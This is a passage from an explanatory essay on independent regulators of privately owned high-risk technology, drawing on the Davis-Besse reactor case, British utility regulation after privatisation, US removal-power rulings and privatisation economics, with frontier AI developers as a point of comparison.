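# Independent regulators of privately owned high-risk technology, and what influence they leave to citizens

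## What an independent regulator is and why private operators have one

An independent regulator is a public body with legal powers over firms, and ministers cannot ordinarily dictate its individual decisions. Many governments rely on such bodies for electricity, water, railways, telecommunications and nuclear power, where private firms run technology that people cannot easily do without or that can hurt many people at once. The firm makes the daily decisions, while the regulator sets conditions, monitors the firm, and can overrule it on matters the law assigns to the regulator.

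### Who decides whether to shut a reactor

In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's commercial reactors, asked the owners of some plants to look for cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor vessel head, the heavy steel lid on top of the reactor. Cracks had turned up elsewhere. Owners could inspect by 31 December or explain why their reactor was safe enough without an inspection. A thorough inspection required shutting the reactor down. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it had already planned to shut down for refuelling.

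Who settles a question like that depends on who owns the plant and on what stands between the owner and the government.

When the state owns a reactor, a minister who wants it off can tell the managers to turn it off, by formal order or by telephone. This power to direct an operator is called ministerial control. The same government bears the loss of electricity and benefits from avoiding an accident, and it answers for the choice at the next election. A state-owned operator can also have a regulator. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a corporation owned by the US federal government, runs its reactors under licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), just as private firms do.

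At Davis-Besse, a private nuclear plant with a regulator, the decision began with the operator, the firm that runs the plant and makes the daily choices its safety depends on. The US Congress later had its auditors, the General Accounting Office, reconstruct what happened, and they published *Nuclear Regulation* in 2004. American law gives plant operators the primary responsibility for safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order them to act, including to shut down, if a plant is not meeting the conditions of its licence and poses an undue risk to the public. NRC staff got as far as drafting such an order. In the covering letter, *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*, they wrote that a "potentially hazardous condition" existed. The order would have required the plant to shut by 31 December and inspect before running again.

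The NRC never imposed the order. After long discussion, the two sides compromised on a mid-February shutdown, which gave FirstEnergy about half the delay it had asked for. On 7 March 2002, with the reactor shut down, the company found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the six-inch steel of the vessel head. Leaking acid had eaten through to the stainless steel lining, which was less than a third of an inch thick, was not designed to hold pressure and had begun to bulge. If the lining had given way and the back-up systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC did not approve a restart until March 2004.

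Without a regulator, the operator decides alone. A government that disagrees can appeal to the firm, go to court if the law offers grounds, or pass a new law, which is slow when a reactor needs to be shut down. The firm will still consider safety, because accidents ruin companies too, but it decides for itself how much weight safety gets.

Artificial intelligence is closer to this last arrangement than nuclear power is. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, software that can write, program and carry out long tasks in many fields. People call the technology high-risk because deliberate misuse, economic disruption or a loss of human control over the systems could harm people who never chose to use them.

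That list of dangers comes from within the industry, in a message that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, issued on the day the company's shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduces part of it. He promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe, and that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. A reader worried about AI may welcome this promise of restraint, but Amodei was also claiming that the decision belongs to Anthropic. FirstEnergy's managers could not have ruled out political pressure in this way, because a public body had the power to close their plant.

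### What counts as citizens' influence

Citizens' influence is the degree to which an operator's decisions would change if citizens' considered preferences changed. Considered preferences are those people would hold after seeing the facts and having time to think.

Under this definition, the public has influence over a firm only if the firm would have acted differently had the public wanted the opposite. A firm that does what the public wants for commercial reasons, and would have done the same against the public's wishes, does not meet this test. Keeping people informed is not enough to meet it either. The NRC's draft letter listed six Ohio state offices and the president of the county's board of commissioners to receive copies, but the agency and the company settled the shutdown date in talks with each other. Citizens turned up in person only after the damage had become public, when *Regulating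 the NRC* (Schaefer, 2002) recorded protesters chanting against the commission.

Under ministerial control, voters choose a government, which instructs the reactor's managers. But general elections depend far more on issues such as taxes and wars than on the condition of a reactor. An independent regulator adds steps between voters and the reactor. Voters elect legislators, who write a statute, which the regulator applies to a firm. Each step can lose some of what voters wanted, but it can also block some of what a minister wanted for reasons unrelated to voters.

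### Why the job does not stay with a minister

In Britain, Parliament created regulators for gas and electricity, water, rail and other industries after the privatisations of the 1980s and 1990s, as John Bourn explained in *The role of the Intosai Privatisation Working Group and regulatory accountability* (2005). Bourn was the country's Comptroller and Auditor General, the official who audits public bodies for Parliament. A water company is still a monopoly after it is sold, because its customers have only one set of pipes, so somebody has to stop the new owners from abusing that position.

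A minister could have regulated these companies, but Bourn gave two reasons for choosing a separate body. It shields the rules of the market from politicians whom an interest group may have "captured", and it lets the regulator plan further ahead than the political calendar allows. He added that the companies benefit too, because they can invest and sign contracts with some confidence that the rules will not change suddenly. This matters a good deal to investors in pipes and power stations, who wait decades for their money back.

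The United States created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to separate safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, not in response to privatisation. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, was responsible for both and drew sharp criticism for trying to do both. Schaefer describes safety as the NRC's primary focus when it started work in 1975. A state that wants the industry to grow can have a conflict of interest in policing its safety, whether or not it owns any reactors.

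Independence comes in degrees. British ministers generally cannot remove a regulator in mid-term, but Bourn noted that they appoint and reappoint regulators, and that the government can ask Parliament to change the law they work under. He called the result "constrained independence". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, scores the arrangements of its members' regulators from 0 to 6, where a higher score means more independence. The average for energy, telecommunications, rail, air transport and water barely changed, from 4.11 in 2018 to 4.14 in 2023. Water scored highest at 4.39 and air transport lowest at 3.70. Independent panels help nominate the leaders of only 46% of these regulators. So it is accurate to say that a government "cannot ordinarily dictate" single decisions, but it can have more influence over who makes them.

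### Economic regulation and safety regulation

Economic regulation covers prices, service quality and investment, and protects customers who cannot switch to another firm. Safety regulation covers accidents and licences to operate, and protects anyone the technology might injure, including people who have never bought anything from the firm.

One firm may answer to both an economic regulator and a safety regulator because either kind of harm can occur without the other. A water company can overcharge households while supplying clean water, and an electricity company can offer low prices because it has put off maintenance. The work also requires different skills, since economists and accountants judge a fair return on capital and engineers judge a cracked tube. The copy list of the NRC letter included Ohio's Public Utilities Commission, a separate body that regulates the price and service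 of utilities. The commission had no power to license the reactor, nor could the NRC set electricity bills.

A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so FirstEnergy had an obvious reason to delay the inspection until a shutdown it was going to pay for anyway. The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about the financial effect on the company. The commission's chairman sharply criticised that report, according to ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*.

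It is hard for outsiders to tell who was right, in large part because of the NRC's record-keeping. The GAO found that the agency had no guidance for shutdown decisions and used guidance meant for licence changes instead. The agency gave no rationale for its decision for more than a year. The auditors and their consultants thought its risk estimate was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepts. This doesn't prove that staff were thinking about FirstEnergy's finances, but anyone who suspected it had no written reasoning to check, which is awkward for a regulator whose authority depends on its impartiality.

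### Privately owned and privately held

A privately owned company belongs to investors rather than the state, whether or not its shares trade on a stock exchange. A privately held company is a privately owned company whose shares are not listed on a public exchange, so it has fewer duties to disclose information. When a company "goes public", it is no longer privately held, but it is still privately owned, and citizens as a body acquire nothing through the listing.

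The main American and British frontier AI developers are all privately owned rather than state-owned. By the start of December 2026, all but one of the five below were listed on a stock exchange or belonged to a listed company.

| Developer | Company whose shares investors hold | Listing status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Not listed; aiming for the first half of 2027 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Nasdaq, since 19 November 2026 |
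| xAI | SpaceX | Nasdaq, since 12 June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Listed |
| Meta's AI unit | Meta | Listed |

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, sold shares to the public in June 2026, just after merging with his AI company xAI. Ruwitch (2026), in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, described the sale as the first of three very large offerings expected from AI companies within the year. SpaceX has traded on the Nasdaq since 12 June (IBTimes Australia, *SpaceX Stock Defies Tech Selloff, Rising 3% as Nvidia Plunges*). Anthropic followed in November and raised $81.3 billion, a new record (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI, the third company, filed for a listing in June but has delayed it. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, reported in September that its chief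 executive, Sam Altman, had told *Fortune* that the company would not rush. By 1 December, OpenAI was aiming to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), a summary of *Financial Times* reporting by the Brazilian business magazine Exame.

Outsiders can learn more about a company once it lists its shares. Anthropic had to file a registration statement before it could sell shares, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports some of the statement's contents. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on revenue of $16.96 billion. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. For OpenAI, Exame reports an operating loss of roughly $13.5 billion in its latest quarter,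 a figure that came through a newspaper. OpenAI replied to the newspaper with numbers it chose itself, such as 1.2 billion weekly users.

A company can list its shares without changing who controls it. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another that elects four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote either, according to The Tech Portal. A citizen who buys the stock gets a claim on the profits and access to the company's reports. Securities law exists for investors, so those reports cover accounts, ownership and risks to the value of the shares. They include a worrying safety test result only if it bears on those subjects, whereas the NRC's inspectors examined the reactor itself, whatever they missed.

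### The cost of changing one decision and the cost of watching

Economists call the time, effort and money that people spend on reaching and enforcing an agreement, beyond the price of the thing itself, transaction costs. Someone who hires a builder to put up a wall pays for the wall, but also spends evenings comparing quotes, argues over the contract, checks the bricks, and may have to pay a lawyer. Governments that want something from a private firm also face transaction costs, and two of these need separate names.

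Intervention cost is the time, money, and legal and political effort a government spends to change one of an operator's decisions. At Davis-Besse, the decision was when to shut down. It took a formal bulletin in August, four reply letters from the company between September and November, a risk assessment, a drafted order and a negotiation to move the shutdown about six weeks from the date FirstEnergy had wanted. Both theory and cases bear on how these costs compare between public and private firms.

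Oversight cost is the continuing cost, to the regulator and the firm combined, of gathering information, setting rules, enforcing them and defending decisions. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants and assesses each operator's performance whether or not anything is wrong.

When a regulator monitors a plant less closely, it can find it harder to defend an order against the operator. The GAO found that the NRC had rated FirstEnergy a good performer during the years when the corrosion was probably spreading, and so inspected it less and asked it fewer questions. NRC inspectors had seen acid deposits on the vessel head and air monitors clogged with the same material, but they did not know what these signs could mean and did not fully report them. When the agency argued with the company about the shutdown date in the autumn of 2001,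 it had incomplete information about the plant, and the company said the vessel head was safe. Better monitoring might not have been enough, since NRC officials told the auditors that the agency would have acted only if it had judged the signs to be a significant safety concern. Still, an order is easier to defend with evidence from the plant itself than with evidence of cracks at other plants.

A regulator's budget is a poor guide to the cost of oversight. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, ran on £36 million a year in 2005, which Bourn thought small compared with the effect of its decisions on companies and their customers. Three years earlier, his office had reported that regulated industries carried a significant burden in dealing with regulators' demands. The cost of that burden appears in the companies' accounts, not the regulator's budget.

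## How control passes from a minister to a regulator

### How British ministers steered state-owned firms

From the 1940s until the privatisations of the 1980s and 1990s, the British state owned the country's coal, gas, electricity and rail industries. Each belonged to a public corporation, whose board was supposed to keep some distance from the ministry. Under the model that Herbert Morrison, a Labour politician, had set out in 1933, ministers would decide what they wanted from an industry and the board would run it.

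Tutton (2019) explains in *Political control of state-owned utilities in the UK* that the nationalisation laws let ministers appoint board members, veto large investment programmes and give the board a formal direction where the national interest required it. Ministers had to answer in Parliament for any direction they gave, and they hardly ever gave one. They preferred to influence boards informally, which let them intervene often without scrutiny from Parliament. In a 1988 book that Tutton quotes, the economists John Vickers and George Yarrow concluded that ministers had done the opposite of what Parliament intended: "general guidance was rarely offered but specific interventions were common."

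Boards had good reason to comply with a minister's requests, because a chairman who refused would need the same minister's approval for his next power station, and perhaps for his next term. Vallely's 1995 newspaper article *It's none of our business any more* gives an example from electricity. The state-owned generating board would burn extra British coal to support the mines, and the government would compensate it.

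This kind of control was quick, but it did little for voters. A household that thought its electricity bill too high could not tell whether the board had chosen expensive coal or a minister had asked for it, and neither had to say. Several people noticed the problem at the time. In 1976 the National Economic Development Office, a public body that advised on industry, proposed "Policy Councils" to sit between ministers and boards, but the government rejected the idea. Privatisation later put a regulator between ministers and the companies.

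### The legal steps

Once investors own a firm, they choose its directors, and a minister can no longer reward or punish the board. The state must then use law to get whatever it still wants from the firm. Moving control from a minister to a regulator usually involves the same few legal steps, though countries vary in how many they take.

The transfer starts with a statute in which Parliament creates the regulator, lists its powers and sets its duties. These duties are the aims the regulator must pursue, such as protecting consumers. The regulator can act only within that statute. A minister who wants it to pursue something else has to persuade Parliament, in public, to change the law.

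The statute also forbids anyone to run the service without a licence. The licence sets conditions on matters such as prices, service or safety, and the regulator can penalise a firm that breaks them. These written conditions replace the minister's telephone calls. Ministers sometimes keep a role in licensing. In the British electricity industry in 1995, the minister and the regulator were jointly responsible for licensing new generators.

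Regulators usually serve fixed terms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, combines these with other limits on the president's control. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms that end at different times, so a new president inherits most of them, and no more than three may belong to one party. A fixed term gives no protection if the president can end it early, so the statute also limited dismissal to "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," which does not include disagreeing with the president.

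A minister who cannot dismiss a regulator might still be able to put pressure on it by cutting its funding. In Britain, utility companies fund their regulators through licence fees, so the regulators do not compete with hospitals for tax revenue. Politicians can still influence how much a regulator may spend.

Regulators also publish reasons for their decisions. *Regulation after delegation* (Thatcher, 2002) compared regulators of competition, utilities, media and finance in Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Before these bodies existed, governments often made decisions in private after negotiating with suppliers. The new regulators published draft decisions, invited comments and released the economic models they relied on. They gave reasons even where the law did not require it, as in Britain. A regulator that gives way to a minister therefore has to write down a justification that rivals,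 journalists and judges can challenge. The NRC did not write down its justification at Davis-Besse.

Finally, firms can appeal, which protects them from a regulator's mistakes and from a minister who tries to act through the regulator. Their use of this right varies widely. Thatcher found 27 court cases in total against the British regulators in his sample between 1990 and 2000. In Germany, firms challenged about 80% of the decisions of the telecommunications and postal regulator, which produced roughly 2,000 cases in about four years. Where Thatcher had figures, most challenges failed. Firms won 27% of their challenges to the Italian competition authority and none of those to the British mergers commission.

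Ministers still control appointments and legislation, as Bourn described, and some can also overrule particular decisions. A few of their powers were very vague. A spokeswoman for Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, told Vallely that the secretary of state could give it a "direction," but that it was unclear how this worked and Ofwat had never received one.

A minister and a regulator can want different things, as happened with the energy regulator, Ofgem. In the mid-2000s the government wanted more renewable electricity, which was then expensive. Ofgem's main duty was to protect consumers, and it took this as a reason to resist. According to Tutton, the government made things worse by refusing to admit that its policy would raise prices. Parliament settled the dispute with the Energy Act 2010, which put cutting carbon emissions alongside affordability in Ofgem's duties. Officials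 then designed a more regular way for ministers to tell a regulator what the government wants, a written statement that would ideally change no more than once in a parliament. By 2019 the water regulator, Ofwat, had such a statement but Ofgem did not.

The Ofgem dispute took years, whereas a minister in 1965 might have settled the matter with a phone call. But in the Ofgem dispute, everyone could see who had changed the policy.

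### Why a government gives power away

The usual explanation for why politicians would choose to have less power starts with the investors' confidence that Bourn mentioned, and a made-up example shows what the government gains from it.

Suppose investors are considering spending £1 billion on a reservoir. It will cost £20 million a year to run, and they need another £50 million a year to recover their money with a reasonable profit. Before construction, the government will readily promise them £70 million a year from water bills. Once the reservoir is built, the investors cannot move it. A minister facing an election could then please customers, at least for a while, by cutting the £70 million to £25 million. The owners would keep supplying water because £25 million still covers the running costs.

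Investors can foresee this, so they will stay away or demand a higher return to cover the risk, and customers then pay for that higher return. Economists call the minister's temptation governmental opportunism. A minister who could not give in to it would get the reservoir more cheaply, so it is in the minister's interest to give up the power to do so. Investors need a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would be hard or expensive.

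An independent regulator helps a government make a commitment to investors about price. The regulator sets the price and has to explain any cut to an appeal body, and the minister cannot dismiss the regulator for setting the price too high. In Thatcher's account of the theory, this is a main reason why governments create independent regulators. The commitment is only partial, since a parliament that created a regulator can abolish it, and investors are relying on abolition being slow and embarrassing.

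The argument applies less well to safety. A reactor's owners want assurance that no minister will close it to win votes, while its neighbours want assurance that no minister will keep it open to avoid power cuts. An independent regulator can reassure both groups, but only the owners are investing, so a government that cares mainly about investment might create a regulator that reassures only them.

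Ministers may also hand over control so that they have someone else to blame when bills go up. Tutton adds that British governments of the period were unusually willing to delegate sensitive decisions, and that low world oil prices made energy bills less of a political issue. If he is right, luck as well as good design contributed to the early success of British regulators.

### A minister without the power to save a ticket

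The legal change became obvious in 1995, when the government was preparing to privatise the railways and someone leaked a plan by John Swift, the rail regulator. Under the plan, 294 of the more than 2,500 stations in use would sell through tickets, which let a passenger make one journey on several companies' trains.

The plan caused a political row. Brian Mawhinney, the transport secretary, said on the radio that it was one option among several and that he would try to get it scrapped, but he had to admit that he had no legal power to make Swift change it. It then emerged that Swift's other two options would also cut through-ticketing drastically. A Labour spokesman claimed that Swift had threatened to resign over the minister's assurances. Swift said that the secretary of state could advise but not direct him, and that Parliament had appointed him to promote the public interest.

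Ten years earlier, a minister who wanted British Rail to keep selling these tickets could have spoken to its chairman. In 1995 Mawhinney could only argue in public, like anyone else. Strong public criticism may well change a regulator's mind, so he still had some influence over Swift, but he could no longer promise passengers a result.

This case is awkward for supporters of independence. If passengers wanted to keep their through tickets, as the outcry suggests, the elected politician was on their side and the legal barrier stood in his way. The influence of citizens, in the sense used here, would have been greater had the minister been able to give an order. (Mawhinney's government had of course chosen to privatise the railway and to create the regulator.)

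Ministers got similar answers elsewhere. In 1993 they asked the newly privatised electricity generators to burn more British coal, a favour the state-owned board used to do for them. Colin Robinson, an economist at the University of Surrey, told Vallely that the generators had "effectively" told them to get lost. In 1994 Clare Spottiswoode, the gas regulator, refused to make British Gas customers pay for insulating private homes, arguing that this was in effect a tax. Labour MPs alleged that she was getting private advice from senior Conservatives and demanded to see it. She never disclosed any. The allegation did not surprise Robinson, because ministers and civil servants had spent 40 years interfering with these industries.

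### Whether politicians left regulators alone

A few disputes don't show how often ministers got their way quietly. Thatcher tried to find out more systematically by looking at how politicians used the powers they had kept. He recorded how many senior regulators had party ties, how many left early and how long they stayed, along with their budgets and how often ministers overturned their decisions. Most of his figures cover 1990 to 2001.

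| Senior regulators, 1990–2001 | Britain | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held or stood for public office | 1 of 33 | 4 of 46 | 2 of 13 | 13 of 41 |
| Publicly linked to a party | 0 of 33 | 21 of 46 | 5 of 13 | 30 of 41 |
| Resigned before the end of a term | 5 of 33 | 6 of 46 | 2 of 12 | 6 of 41 |
| Average tenure at the competition authorities | 6.4 years | 7.5 years | 7.7 years | 5.3 years |

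No government in the sample formally dismissed a regulator. Those who resigned often left for personal reasons or better jobs, though Thatcher could not always tell forced resignations from voluntary ones and so counted both. Regulators typically outlasted ministers, and often whole governments. Party ties were more common in Italy than elsewhere in the sample, especially at the communications regulator, where almost every member had a clear party affiliation. A regulator can have both party ties and expertise, as Giuliano Amato did when he headed the Italian competition authority from 1994 to 1997.

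Ministers rarely overruled competition authorities. The German economics minister could allow a merger that the competition authority had blocked, and did so six times between 1973 and 2000. In 14 cases between 1990 and 1997, British ministers rejected the Office of Fair Trading's recommendation on whether to refer a merger for investigation.

The evidence on appointments is stronger than the evidence on overruling, because an unused power to overrule may mean either that the minister has lost interest or that an informal request was enough. British ministers also left their formal powers unused under nationalisation, when they interfered constantly. Thatcher concluded that if politicians did control regulators, they did so by other means, such as informal relationships or tight budgets. Some budgets were tight. The French competition authority spent €1.9 million in 2000, while its British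 counterparts spent €68.6 million between them.

Long tenure and few party ties are stronger evidence of independence, because they weaken the hold ministers had over the compliant old boards. But the tenure figures cover only three people in Germany and five in Britain. Tutton's interviews with two of the energy regulators from the early years after privatisation add a little more support, as both confirmed that ministers had not intruded significantly. Former regulators have some reason to remember it that way, but their account fits the public quarrels of the 1990s, which would probably not have happened if private pressure had worked.

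### How governments take independence back

Most of the regulators Thatcher wrote about were then less than twenty years old. Governments have since found several ways to undo or rearrange what they set up.

**Water in England and Wales.** A regulator can be abolished even if a fixed term protects its head from dismissal. On 20 January 2026 the British government published a white paper setting out planned legislation to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. A single new regulator for England would take over Ofwat's work and the water duties of three other public bodies, including the Environment Agency, according to Mondaq's *Water Sector Reforms*. Ofwat welcomed the plan, which followed public fury over rising bills, sewage pollution and executive bonuses. Wales, which Ofwat also covers, will need its own arrangement.

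Ofwat still exists and has continued to investigate companies. The Independent's *Water companies face biggest overhaul in a generation as new regulator unveiled* (2026) reported in January that Ofwat was unlikely to be formally abolished before 2027. The government had still not introduced the necessary Water Bill on 4 November, when MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee published their report on the plans, *Reforming the water sector* (2026). The report called for the new system to be in place by 2030.

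The regulator's job will go to a new body rather than to a minister, and that body is meant to have stronger powers over companies. It will have a team for each company and will be able to inspect without notice. But ministers could still weaken its independence. The environment department has suggested that, to get results quickly, the department itself will need powers to amend the main water laws, and the MPs want those powers clearly and narrowly defined. The MPs also worry that a regulator working so closely with companies could end up serving them, and have asked the government to secure its independence from the companies.

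Other parts of the plan would give ministers and consumers more influence. Business Quarter's *Water Bill widens state ownership options* (2026) reported that the bill would repeal limits on the government's shareholdings in the large water companies, which date from privatisation and are below 3% in every case. Ministers say they still want private investment, but for investors a promise made in 1989 now looks somewhat less secure, though it has held for more than 35 years. In late November the government also announced that CCW, the consumer body for water, would become a "Water Watchdog" that can demand action from the companies and the regulator.

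**Passenger rail.** The government is taking train operators back into public ownership. The Passenger Railway Services (Public Ownership) Act 2024 lets a state-owned company take over services as the private firms' contracts end. South Western Railway was the first to transfer under the Act, in May 2025, and the government planned to transfer the rest by the end of 2027. The state already owned most of the track. Tutton notes that rail had always been an unusual case because the government pays for so much of it.

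The Office of Rail and Road, the successor to Swift's office, has survived the change of ownership, but it has less to decide when the government owns both the trains and the track. The Railways Bill that ministers introduced in November 2025 would put the two under one state-owned body, Great British Railways, and let the transport secretary give it directions. Ministers had the same kind of power over the old nationalised boards, and the risk is that they will again prefer private telephone calls to formal directions.

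**Commissioners in the United States.** The American change is the most direct, because the president has dismissed commissioners. In February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which requires independent agencies to send their major rules to a White House office for review before adopting them. Earlier presidents had generally applied this review only to agencies they controlled. In March he fired the two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member and former chairman of the NRC, who had four years of his term left.

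Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held that limiting the president's power to remove FTC commissioners was unconstitutional, and overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed such limits. The majority reasoned that an agency that writes binding rules, judges cases and sues firms is using the president's executive power, so the president must be able to remove the people who run it.

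The ruling itself covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, counts dozens of agencies with similar protections, which it considers legally precarious. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) takes the ruling to include the NRC. The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies* (2026) reported that in October the Supreme Court let the firing of a member of the National Labor Relations Board stand by declining to review it. The main exception is the Federal Reserve, the central bank. On the same day as the Slaughter ruling, the court upheld the protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of its distinct history.

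The executive order also has more force now, because the president can fire an agency head who refuses to submit a rule for review. If the NRC were drafting its order against Davis-Besse today, a president could threaten to fire the commissioners for signing it or for refusing to sign it, depending on whether the president wanted the plant shut.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before an agency can act. Since commissions usually give the president's party a bare majority, a supermajority rule would force that party to win over at least one member from the other side. The rule would also make the agency slower and sometimes unable to act at all, which is a serious drawback when it must decide whether to shut a reactor.

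### The case for ministerial control, and against it

Chief Justice John Roberts based his opinion partly on democratic accountability. He argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, because otherwise the president cannot answer to the people for what those officials do. If power is spread among commissions, voters cannot tell whom to blame or vote out for a bad decision.

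Richard Caborn, a Labour MP who chaired the trade and industry committee, made a similar complaint about Britain in 1995. He told Vallely that electricity and gas each had a regulator, but nobody was responsible for the nation's energy policy. He thought that politicians should define the national interest, and that a few appointees were setting industrial strategy without having to justify their decisions. The claim that they didn't have to justify their decisions is overstated, given how much regulators published. His point about policy is stronger. A regulator with a narrow duty tends to treat everything outside it as somebody else's responsibility, as Ofgem did with carbon emissions.

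In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor named nuclear energy among the functions that Congress and presidents had long agreed to keep at a distance from party politics. She wrote that decisions about these functions should depend on expertise and the public good as well as on who is in office. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) quotes Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor, who recalled that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission resisted Trump's efforts to favour coal during his first term. Freeman strongly doubts that this would happen again.

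The commission may already be more compliant. Mondaq's *Slaughtering The Independent Agency?* notes that it began work on connecting very large electricity users to the grid at the energy secretary's direction, months before the ruling. But this is weak evidence, because the law has long allowed the secretary to propose rules to the commission.

Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the result. He wrote that a firm out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but a president who controls every agency can follow it with a new rule from a second and a prosecution from a third. He thinks Congress and the courts should take back much of the power that agencies now hold. Until they do, a president has more ways to pressure a private firm than any British minister had to pressure a nationalised board.

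Roberts's accountability argument is good when the public can see the order. If a minister directs a reactor to close and publishes the direction, voters know whom to thank or blame. But the British record suggests that politicians often avoid using this power openly, and voters cannot punish a decision they never learn about. The power to dismiss is especially easy to use in private, because a threat of dismissal is most effective when the president never has to carry it out.

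Tutton proposes a compromise for any future state-owned utility. An independent agency would stand between ministers and the firm. Ministers would give the agency a public brief, including how to trade one political aim against another, and then leave the brief unchanged for some years. With such a brief, Ofgem would have known in 2005 how much extra consumers should pay for cleaner electricity. A minister would also have had to put that figure in writing, and Tutton doubts that any institutional design can guarantee such openness when a decision will be unpopular.

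## What it costs a government to intervene in a public or a private firm

Once investors owned Britain's power stations, a minister could no longer make them burn more coal by telephoning. Sappington and Stiglitz (1987), in *Privatization, Information and Incentives*, argued that the main difference between public and private firms is that a government can intervene more easily in a firm it owns.

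In most other respects, Sappington and Stiglitz thought the two kinds of firm much alike. Congress leaves the running of the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors to a board, as small shareholders do with FirstEnergy's, and the board delegates to a chief executive, and so on down to managers who know the plant. The government can overrule those managers in either kind of firm, but doing so is harder in a private one. The US government rescued the carmaker Chrysler from bankruptcy, for example, only after public hearings and careful legal scrutiny. Sappington and Stiglitz contrasted this with France's supersonic airliner, their example of how hard it is for a state to stop covering the losses of an enterprise it owns.

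When a government can easily intervene in a firm, the firm's managers can therefore become careless about costs. Schmidt (1995) models this in *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization*. A government that owns a firm can see its costs, so it pays them and orders the output worth having at that cost. The manager gains nothing by working to reduce them. When the firm is private, the owner knows its costs but the government does not. The government therefore has to leave the owner some profit when costs are low, and the owner works harder to earn it. However, the government buys too little when costs are high. Schmidt assumes, but does not derive, that a government knows less about firms it doesn't own.

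### An auction that would make ownership irrelevant

If a contract could give a firm exactly the same goals as the government, the government would never need to intervene, so the cost of intervening would not matter. Sappington and Stiglitz describe an auction that does this under strict conditions.

The government wants some quantity Q of a service, which is worth V(Q) in money to the public. It auctions the right to supply the service and promises to pay the winner P(Q) = V(Q), the full public value of whatever the firm produces. At least two firms bid. They share the same beliefs about costs and are risk-neutral, meaning they care about their average profit and not about how much it might vary. The winner learns the actual cost, C(Q), only after the auction, just before production.

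In an invented example, a town wants flood pumps. Each pump is equally likely to cost £30 million or £70 million, and nobody will know which until after the auction.

| Pumps built | Value to the town (£m) | Value minus cost, at £30m each | Value minus cost, at £70m each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 2 | 160 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 180 | 90 | −30 |

The winner's profit is V(Q) − C(Q) minus its bid. Because it has already paid the bid when it decides how many pumps to build, it picks the number with the highest V(Q) − C(Q), which is also the best number for the town. It builds two pumps if they are cheap, for a surplus of £100 million, and one if they are expensive, for a surplus of £30 million, so the average surplus is £65 million. Competition pushes the winning bid up to £65 million, because a rival could outbid any lower offer and still expect a profit. The town pays the winner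 exactly what the pumps are worth to it and keeps the £65 million bid, so it gets the whole expected surplus without needing to know what a pump costs.

Sappington and Stiglitz call this result the Fundamental Privatization Theorem. When the conditions hold, a government cannot do better by producing the service itself. They took the payment rule from Loeb and Magat's *Decentralized method for utility regulation* (1979), which proposed paying utilities a subsidy based on the benefit customers get beyond the price they pay, and recovering some or all of it by making firms bid for the franchise. Sharkey, in *Decentralized method for utility regulation: a comment* (1979), thought the subsidy would be unworkable on its own but saw considerable merit in combining it with bidding, provided the firm's excess profit stayed small.

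Schmidt compares the theorem with the economist Oliver Williamson's argument that a public firm should never perform worse than a private one. A state that owns a firm could run it exactly as a private owner would and step in only when it could do better. If both arguments are right, ownership makes no difference. This holds even for a selfish government, if it is rational and well organised. But both arguments require that the government can pay the firm any sum, and that the parties can write a contract covering every event in the firm's lifetime.

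Nobody can write such a contract, and Sappington and Stiglitz knew of no major case in which anyone had run their auction. The theorem is useful mainly as a checklist, since each condition that fails is a reason why selling a firm might go wrong. Some of the failures can affect any industry. Bidders may be scarce. American oil and gas auctions of the time attracted fewer than two bidders per tract on average. Officials may also cheat. In Stiglitz (2008), *Foreword*, which introduces a book about privatisation, Stiglitz recalled that the rules on who qualified to bid left ample room for rigging auctions in Russia and elsewhere. A mayor who sees the winner make £35 million on cheap pumps might tax the money away, which is the governmental opportunism that investors in reservoirs fear. Other failures matter much more when the technology is dangerous.

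### When the firm cannot pay for the accident

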